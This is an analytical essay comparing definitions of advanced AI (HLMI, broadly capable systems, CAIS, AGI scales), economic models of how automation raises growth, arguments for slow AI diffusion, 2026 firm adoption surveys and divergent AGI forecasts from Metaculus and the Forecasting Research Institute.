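Drexler was right in 2019 that AI would be useful for many tasks before anyone built a self-improving agent that could do everything. Ngo, who disagreed with much of Drexler's report, also expected this. He thought AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. Drexler was also right that people would run AI as many separate processes, and that AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

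Drexler was wrong about what those processes would have in common. In 2019 he expected many separately developed systems, but a few general models now do much of the work. He also hoped that people would have time to use advanced services to prepare defenses before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai asked where this time would come from, since somebody could combine the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Foundation models make Dai's question more pressing, because the model that provides the services can also run the agent. In the 2023 version of his model, Drexler accepts that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought and that people will probably build them.

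Dai also worried that the services most useful for safety would come late. A service that helps invent a new technology may have plenty of data and clear measures of success, but judging how much that technology will disrupt society takes broad understanding, and there are few past examples to learn from. Shah suggested developing services to help with these judgments but couldn't say how they would work.

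Drexler's advice could be good even if his description is wrong. Ngo thought CAIS was most valuable as a research agenda, because it encourages people to study how systems made of bounded parts might be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. But he tentatively recommended that technical researchers focus on agents with unbounded goals, since these seemed more likely to cause a catastrophe. He noted that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This comparison treats the two risks as separate, but if limits on services also make it harder for someone to assemble a dangerous agent, work on those limits reduces the larger risk too.

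*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes Drexler's recent writing as an attempt to make readers aware of what people could build, rather than quite a forecast or a prescription. On that reading, the popularity of general models and agents doesn't refute him, but it does mean that developers have to add separation themselves, because they can no longer expect it to come from the way they build AI. A company can restrict a coding agent to one project, erase its memory afterward, disconnect it from the internet and have another developer's model check its work. The agent would be less convenient and would sometimes fail for lack of information it could easily have looked up. Drexler had hoped that the safe way to develop AI would require little or no sacrifice of speed or usefulness, but for agents of this kind it clearly requires some.

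## From what machines can do to a change in society

All three proposals describe what machines can do, but "radically transformative" refers to the resulting change in society. Several steps lie between a new capability and that change, and some can take decades.

Suppose a program can read a car-insurance claim, study photographs of the damage and set a fair payment. A machine can then do the task, but insurers have little reason to use the program unless it costs less than their assessors. Even if it does, insurers have to decide to buy it, and regulators have to allow it. An insurer that just gives the program to its assessors will settle claims a little faster. To gain much more, it has to reorganize so that most claims never reach a person and the assessors do other work. Even then, cheaper car insurance doesn't transform society by itself. That takes similar changes across much of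 the economy, or one change with very large consequences.

HLMI covers feasibility and price but not adoption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definition of a broadly capable system requires only feasibility, while Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages also requires a price close to that of human labor. CAIS assumes some adoption, because services work for clients. Drexler explains how the services would coordinate with one another, but not how hospitals, courts or factories would reorganize around them.

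None of the three models includes economic growth or any other lasting change. Each assumes that such change would follow once machines could do enough, so it matters how much more an economy can produce when machines take over most of its tasks.

### How much automation can raise output

Many tasks are worth little without others. A faster bricklaying robot doesn't get more houses finished if nobody is free to do the wiring. Aghion, Jones and Jones build a model of the whole economy on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks in shortest supply limit total output.

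In the strictest version, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a company has 100 workers building houses, and each house takes ten tasks that need equal amounts of work, so ten workers do each task. Machines take over five tasks, and the 50 workers who did them move to the other five. Each remaining task now has 20 workers, so the company can build twice as many houses. It can't build more, however fast the machines are, because every house still needs the five human tasks.

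If machines take over a share β of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − β) times as many workers, and output can rise by at most the same factor.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output, compared with before | Machine work needed to reach it, per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | Equal to 100 workers |
| 90% | 10 times | Equal to 900 workers |
| 99% | 100 times | Equal to 9,900 workers |

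These are the same ceilings that the bottleneck formula gives for AI research. If the economy took 20 years to reach them, it would grow by about 3.5%, 12% or 26% a year. Only the last is within the 20–30% that Cotra uses as her threshold for transformative AI. A system that could do 90% of all paid tasks would bring growth into that range only if the economy adjusted in about ten years.

The ceilings also depend on workers being able to change jobs. If machines take over nine of the ten house-building tasks, but only half of the 90 displaced workers can learn the tenth, the number of workers on that task rises from ten to 55. Output then rises to 5.5 times its original level instead of ten times.

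### When the ceilings don't hold

Fixed proportions are too strict for most of the economy. If furniture becomes nearly free while haircuts stay expensive, people can buy more furniture and fewer haircuts. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero under fixed proportions and rises as people switch more readily. If machines are unlimited and σ is below 1, Aghion and colleagues' equations imply a ceiling of

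[1/(1 − β)]^(1/(1 − σ))

A σ of 0.5 squares the ceilings in the table, raising them to 4, 100 and 10,000 times. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough cheap goods can make up for any shortage of what people produce.

Aghion and colleagues treat values below 1 as the natural case. When farming became more productive, food became cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Spending moved toward services that are harder to improve, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

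Machines also require investment. Building ten times as many houses takes machines that do the work of 900 people. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, much as Drexler's "asymptotically comprehensive" services approach full coverage without reaching it. The economy settles into steady rather than explosive growth. People still earn about two-thirds of all income, even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive. This result holds only if automation doesn't outpace investment by too much.

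Growth behaves differently if nothing is left for people to do. Output then depends only on machines, which can build more machines, and the economy's growth rate is

g + sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machinery, δ is the rate at which machinery wears out, and g is the rate at which A improves. If people invest 20% of output, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year, 5% of machinery wears out each year, and A improves by 1% a year, then the economy grows by 6% a year. Once A has doubled, the economy grows by 16% a year.

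In this model, automating the last 1% of tasks can therefore matter more than automating the first 99%, which is an economic argument for HLMI's strict requirement that machines can do every task. But the HLMI definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself. If people keep wanting human therapists and juries, some human labor will remain essential even after HLMI arrives, and the ceiling may remain too.

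Automating research raises output by another route, because new ideas make both workers and machines more productive. A single increase in the share of research that machines do makes the economy richer, but under Aghion and colleagues' usual assumptions it doesn't permanently speed up growth. Continuing automation does, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Technology then improves at a yearly rate of

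(c + n)/(1 − φ)

where n is the growth in the number of researchers, c is the growth in their effectiveness from this concentration, and φ describes how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. With n at 1% and φ at 0.5, technology improves by 2% a year without further automation. If automation adds a c of 2%, it improves by 6%.

If AI does all the research, whether growth explodes depends on φ. When φ is positive, each advance speeds up the next, and output in the model becomes infinite by a definite date. When φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder to find, and progress can slow down even with no people involved. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that innovation is getting harder, which points to a low φ. Part of the difficulty may come from the limits of human minds, since researchers have ever more to learn before they can contribute, and AI might overcome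 that. But if the easy discoveries are running out, AI will also find new ones harder to make.

An explosion doesn't always require full automation. When σ is exactly 1, automating half of production and half of research can be enough if ideas raise output strongly. The economist Phil Trammell found a mistake in Aghion and colleagues' proof of this case and gave a correct one.

Full automation might not produce an explosion in economic growth either, because natural laws could limit progress on an essential task. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get.

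Other economists disagree about how likely an explosion is. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus looked for early signs of one in economic data and concluded that it was not near. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, treated growth above 30% a year as a serious possibility this century. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines can substitute for people in everything that matters.

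### The case for slow diffusion

Aghion and colleagues' main model takes the pace of automation as given. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this pace will be slow. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organizations, habits and laws. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Some people already make simple apps with them, but society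 has not yet reached the point where extreme personalization of software is routine.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. Switching to electricity didn't bring factory owners large savings until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarizes, found that the gains came only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much, and moving workers into factories took time.

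Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which used a more complicated model, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already recognized the illness.

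Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes are dangerous or expensive. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash freely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring AI's spread by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of use saved about 15 minutes. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes this mistake as confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day,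 but that doesn't change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

A common reply is that slow change can still be extreme. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could spread gradually and yet differ in kind from every earlier technology. Steam power supports part of this argument, since it took decades to affect productivity but still started the Industrial Revolution, the standard for radical change. Predicting that AI will spread slowly is therefore a claim about when it will transform society, not how much. But Narayanan and Kapoor usually compare AI to electricity, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank one level below radical, so Narayanan and Kapoor may also disagree with their critics about the size of the change.

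Some of the dispute is about the name. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that "normal technology" suggests smartphones and autocorrect, while Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path to AGI-like agents. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed as well how they disagree with people who expect superintelligence.

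A deeper disagreement concerns where progress happens. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which developers learn from products in use, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its laboratory. METR's findings at Anthropic favor the laboratory account for AI research, because Anthropic both develops and uses the AI and can reorganize its own work without waiting for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design doesn't remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as drug trials and building permits. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

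Competition could also shorten the delay. Established factories had to rebuild before they benefited from electricity, but a new insurer could build its business around AI assessors from the start. If it charges much less, it can take customers from older companies faster than they can change. It would still need a license, capital and customers who trust it, so competition should shorten the delay most in lightly regulated businesses such as software and advertising.

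### What firms and workers did with AI in 2026

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The figure had risen to 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Between December and May, 20–23% of firms had expected to be using AI within six months, so adoption has slightly exceeded their expectations.

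Older figures aren't comparable with current ones. Until November 2025, the survey question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers AI used in any business function, so a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements may count as a user now but not before. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the two series separately. His chart shows that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to October 2026.

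The question measures only whether a firm uses AI at all. An insurer that used AI to draft one marketing leaflet counts the same as an insurer that handed all its claims over to AI. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) measured depth of use with extra questions asked between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them. AI had led to job cuts in just 2% of firms.

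Job cuts were more likely at firms that used AI in more functions or had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for these differences, the analysis found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This is consistent with reorganization affecting employment more than access to AI does, but the correlation could also arise because firms already planning cuts invested more in AI.

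Surveys of people give higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with about 18% of firms at the end of the year. Both figures can be correct, because large firms employ many people and some workers use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

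A business can use AI without reorganizing around it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The owners were all alumni of a Goldman Sachs training program, so they don't represent small businesses generally.

There is less evidence about results. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of the owners who used AI said it had helped their business, but that figure doesn't distinguish trivial benefits from large ones. 84% said AI had not changed their workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially. AI may have helped them, or successful firms may have had more money to spend on it.

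A large gain in one activity can also lead to a smaller gain in what customers use. Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work behind a new app, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, a company can then release about 43% more apps. Downloads might rise even less, because they also depend on people's needs and attention. Growth in the amount of code written would therefore overstate growth in apps released, which could in turn overstate growth in use.

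So far, the 2026 figures fit the slow-diffusion argument better than the expectation of sudden change. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after HLMI or a broadly capable system, because most firms in the surveys use AI to assist people. A firm that could buy AI work that needed no human help, at a tenth of the price of human labor, would have a much stronger reason to reorganize.

### Change without broad automation

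AI could also transform society without first spreading through the economy. The surveillance and autonomous weapons in Karnofsky's longer definition might do this. For surveillance, he had in mind AI that greatly reduces the labor needed to interpret large amounts of data.

Suppose a government wants to listen to every phone call that 10 million people make, and each person talks for 15 minutes a day. That is 2.5 million hours of conversation, which would take 312,500 listeners working eight-hour days. Few governments could hire that many people or trust them all. Software that did the listening for one cent per hour of conversation would cost $25,000 a day. Automating this one narrow task would hardly change the economy, but it may make organizing an opposition party impossible.

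Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matter less when a government is using the AI. A government doesn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganize, and it can change or ignore the laws that would restrict a business. Autonomous weapons might also remove a check on rulers, who have always needed soldiers willing to obey them. National output could stay the same, so economic data might not reveal the change.

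It is less clear whether such a change would be radical or narrow, like the change nuclear weapons brought to warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think surveillance could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent, but say this depends more on politics than on technology. They also consider such effects far smaller than those of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky said that whether a leap in surveillance would count depended on how it played out. A dictatorship in one country probably wouldn't count, but one that covered most of the world and could never be overthrown might, since it could control how most people live for centuries.

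Karnofsky's other route is a single decisive technology that AI develops. This route doesn't require AI to automate most work, but the technology may still have to spread widely before it changes society. If AI designed a cheap fusion reactor in a week, countries would still have to license, finance and build thousands of them. A surveillance program could take effect sooner because it can run on phones and cameras that people already own.

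## How the three proposals differ when applied to the same cases

HLMI, a broadly capable system and CAIS differ most clearly in cases that meet some of their conditions but not others. They are easy to confuse because each would involve machines doing a very large share of human work.

### What each proposal requires

In the table, "optional" means that machines can meet the definition with or without agents.

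| | HLMI | Broadly capable system | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Tasks | Distinct tasks people do for pay | Services, including the service of building new ones |
| How much | Every task | A stated share, such as 50%, 90% or 99% | Coverage that keeps growing toward every task |
| Standard of performance | Better than human workers | At least as good as a typical human | No fixed standard |
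| Cost | Lower than human workers | No condition | No condition |
| One system or many | Either | One | Many |
| Agents | Optional | Optional | Some, with bounded tasks |
| How new abilities arise | Not specified | Not specified | Development services build new services |
| Effect on society | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

Only CAIS explains where new abilities come from. Drexler was proposing a way to organize AI, whereas the other two definitions come from surveys, whose designers needed an event that respondents could put a date on. This difference in purpose also helps explain why the survey definitions have sharper thresholds.

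### Four invented cases

- **The office model.** One AI model can do 60% of all paid tasks as well as a typical worker and at the same cost. It can't do physical work.
- **The service economy.** Thousands of specialized services can together do every task more cheaply than people. No single service is broad.
- **The energy discovery.** A system that can only search for new materials finds one that makes energy extremely cheap. The result changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.
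- **The expensive agent.** One agent can do every task better than human workers, but it costs fifty times as much as they do.

| | HLMI | Broadly capable system | CAIS | Radically transformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office model | No | Yes at 50%, no at 90% | No | Depends on its effects |
| Service economy | Yes, if the work is also better | No | Yes | Depends on adoption |
| Energy discovery | No | No | No | Yes |
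| Expensive agent | No | Yes | No | Depends on its effects |

The office model is far from HLMI. It can't do 40% of tasks, and it does the rest no better or more cheaply than people. Whether it is a broadly capable system depends on the threshold, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow 50% as well as 90%. It may also meet Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative AI, which includes systems that cost as much as people, if its tasks accounted for over half of world wages in 2016. It isn't CAIS, because nothing in the case can build the abilities that the model lacks. Its effect on society might be modest. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, automating 60% of them raises output to at most 2.5 times its previous level. Because the model costs as much as people do, employers also have little reason to use it unless they can't find enough workers.

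The service economy can count as HLMI even though each service is narrow, because that definition covers what all machines can do together. To qualify, the services must do the work better than people as well as more cheaply, and coordinate it without human help. They are CAIS because "every task" includes developing AI, so some of the services must be able to build others. They aren't a broadly capable system, even if customers reach all of them through a single chat window, because the program behind the window only passes on requests and can't do the tasks itself.

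The system behind the energy discovery meets none of the three definitions because it does only one thing. It is still radically transformative, since that term depends only on the size of the effect. It also meets Karnofsky's short definition, but not his longer one, which requires AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing the technology. A program that only searches for materials couldn't do that.

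Whether AI caused the revolution in this case also depends on how soon physicists would have found the same material without it. AI clearly caused the revolution if they would have needed another century, but hardly did if they would have needed only another year. Neither Karnofsky nor Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say how much earlier a change must happen because of AI to count as AI's doing.

The expensive agent is a broadly capable system at any threshold, because the definition has no limit on cost. Cost is the only reason it isn't HLMI. If its cost halved every year, it would become cheaper than people in a little under six years (2⁵·⁶ ≈ 50), and HLMI would arrive without any improvement in what the agent could do. It isn't CAIS, and if its goals are open-ended, it is the kind of system that Drexler argued against. Until its price fell, people would use it only for work worth far more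 than the usual wage, such as designing a vaccine early in a pandemic. A few uses like that could still be enough to cause radical transformation.

### How the definitions relate

CAIS could be one way of reaching HLMI, as the service economy illustrates. It isn't the only way, because a single agent that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also be HLMI. CAIS also doesn't guarantee HLMI, because its services can expand toward every task without covering them all, and some might cost more than the people they could replace.

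HLMI and broadly capable systems overlap, but neither includes the other. A single machine that achieves HLMI on its own is also a broadly capable system at every threshold. The service economy can be HLMI even if it contains no broadly capable system. The expensive agent is a broadly capable system but not HLMI.

A broadly capable system and CAIS can coincide, even though the first requires a single system and the second requires many. This happens if one model provides thousands of services under different instructions, as Drexler allowed in 2023. Neither definition specifies whether to count the model or the services, and Anthropic's reliance on Claude suggests that this case may be the usual one.

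Whether a system is radically transformative is logically separate from whether it meets any of the three definitions. In the energy discovery case, a system without broad capabilities is radically transformative, while a broadly capable system that nobody can afford to run may have little effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore make a prediction that the definitions don't imply when they name the three proposals as examples of radically transformative AI.

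### Superintelligence and AGI

Several other definitions of advanced AI compete with these three, and most describe mental ability instead of paid work. Bostrom, whose definition Karnofsky quotes, calls an intellect superintelligent if it thinks far better than people do in nearly every area that matters. This is a higher standard of performance than HLMI, which requires machines to be only slightly better than people at each task. But it requires less in other ways, since a superintelligence could be expensive to run and have no control over robots.

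*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale that rates a system by its breadth and by how well it performs compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is "Competent AGI" if it matches at least the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. A general system must be able to learn new skills but doesn't have to do physical work. Like the definition of HLMI, the scale concerns feasibility, not adoption.

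Their scale also covers narrow systems. The materials program in the energy discovery might rank as superhuman narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rank would reflect only the program's skill and would not measure the revolution that followed.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn lasting new information from experience.

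Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because its memory score is zero. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages over several ways of combining the scores, some of which penalize imbalance more than others, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

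They also say that their definition concerns human-level AI. They have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI at the level of the economy, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. That is nearly HLMI, except that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. The service economy could count as Replacement AI if its work were good enough. The expensive agent couldn't, although it would presumably be AGI by their main definition.

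Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* cites this image when describing the minimum for superintelligence, which is many AGIs that each surpass the top human expert and think 100 times as fast as people. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and points out that no human can do this.

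The next table applies the same questions to these alternatives. It uses Competent AGI to represent the whole scale of levels because Morris and colleagues consider that level the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI.

| | Superintelligence | Competent AGI | AGI as a well-educated adult | Country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Cognitive domains | Non-physical tasks | Ten cognitive abilities | Fields of expert work |
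| How much | Virtually all | Most | All ten | Most |
| Standard of performance | Far better than people | Median adult with the skill | Well-educated adult | Better than a Nobel Prize winner |
| Cost | No condition | No condition | No condition | No condition |
| One system or many | Not specified | One | One | Many copies of one model |
| Agents | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
| How new abilities arise | Not specified | The system learns new skills | The system learns and remembers | Not specified |
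| Effect on society | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

The office model rates much higher when physical work is left out. Suppose 35% of paid tasks are physical. The model can do 60% of all paid tasks, none of them physical, so it can do 60/65, or 92%, of the non-physical ones. A system that falls far short of HLMI could therefore be well past the breadth that Competent AGI requires, provided it can also learn new skills.

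*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) similarly tests definitions of AGI against a real claim, that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under the scale of levels, the ten-ability test or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under definitions based on economic value, the result was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The verdicts are one person's judgment and rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might change some of them. But better systems wouldn't remove the underlying disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

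How AGI is defined can matter outside research. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### How the definition moves the forecast

Two organizations' 2026 forecasts for "general" AI are about two decades apart. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI.

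| | Weakly general AI | General AI | AGI in the panel's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Four tests, including a video game | A long conversation, two exams and a model car | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | No | Yes | No |
| Cost | No condition | No condition | At most five times that of human labor |
| Median forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
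| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 2039 to 2065 for experts |

The weaker Metaculus question requires a single system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists them:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
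- It must score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common sense to test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

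The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game, which excludes a set of specialized programs joined together for the purpose. An economy of specialized AI services could therefore do every job in the world without meeting this requirement.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the stronger question, also specifies one unified system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki gives the remaining criteria. The system must average 90% on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS test at the first attempt. It must also be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent,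 so software alone isn't enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to that of a broadly capable system. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the same post instead mentions "top human performance", which is a higher standard.

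The expensive agent could qualify as general AI on Metaculus today, but it would not meet the criteria of the institute's question until its cost fell tenfold. If the cost halved every year, that would take a little over three years, and it would qualify as HLMI more than two years after that, with no change in its abilities.

The institute's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. A 50% chance by 2050 under that condition means a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates puts the overall 50% point around 2057. These are only estimates, because the medians may come from different people.

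The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the others will take five years to recognize it should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized an earlier question to the same panel for asking what panelists would say instead of what would happen. A commenter in that discussion defended such questions, saying that researchers often use them to encourage honest answers.

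### Separating definitions from respondents

The two Metaculus questions are the best evidence here of how a definition alone affects forecasts, because about 1,800 and 1,900 people answered them on the same site. The medians are a little over three years apart, and most of that gap probably comes from one question's stricter tests.

Respondents can disagree by as much or more even when the definition stays fixed. The institute's experts and superforecasters differ by three years in their AGI forecasts. The institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. The wording and measuring method were the same for everyone, so the nine-year range comes from the respondents.

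Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions the panel had answered, disagreement between the experts contributed about half of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty contributed the rest. If variation here means variance, a combined forecast with a standard deviation of 20 years would still have one of about 14 years if all the experts agreed on the average date.

The gap of 17 to 20 years between Metaculus and the institute is harder to attribute, because both the definitions and the respondents differ. Part of it must come from the definitions, since professional work in every office occupation covers far more than a few exams and a model car. But comparison with the AI researchers suggests that the respondents matter too. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' combined forecast for HLMI was 2047, three years before the date the institute's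 experts gave for AGI. HLMI also requires physical work and a lower cost than human labor, so if only the definitions mattered, its date should be the later one.

Differences between the questions may explain some of this reversal. HLMI can consist of many machines that nobody sells, while the institute requires a single commercial system that a majority of panelists agree qualifies. We don't know how much of the gap comes from these definitions, but researchers could estimate it by giving each question to a random half of each group.

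When a forecast is made can matter more than either. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in October 2042, and about a year later they expected it in January 2026. Their forecast moved forward by almost 17 years while the criteria stayed the same. January 2026 has since passed, and the question is still open.

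Taken together, Metaculus forecasts don't put related milestones in the order their names suggest. The median forecast from 357 users was that superintelligence would arrive 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Added to the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. However, medians from different groups don't have to add up, and a superintelligence might not be able to build a model car, which the "general" AI question requires.

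Forecasts of ability also differ from forecasts of effect. The median Metaculus forecast is that the world economy will be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, far below the 20–30% that Cotra uses to define transformative AI, though only 35 people answered. The institute's experts, by contrast, seem to expect radical change without AGI. On average they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, while their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognize AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, so a small gap would mean little, but one this large suggests that at least some of the experts take something like the energy discovery seriously.
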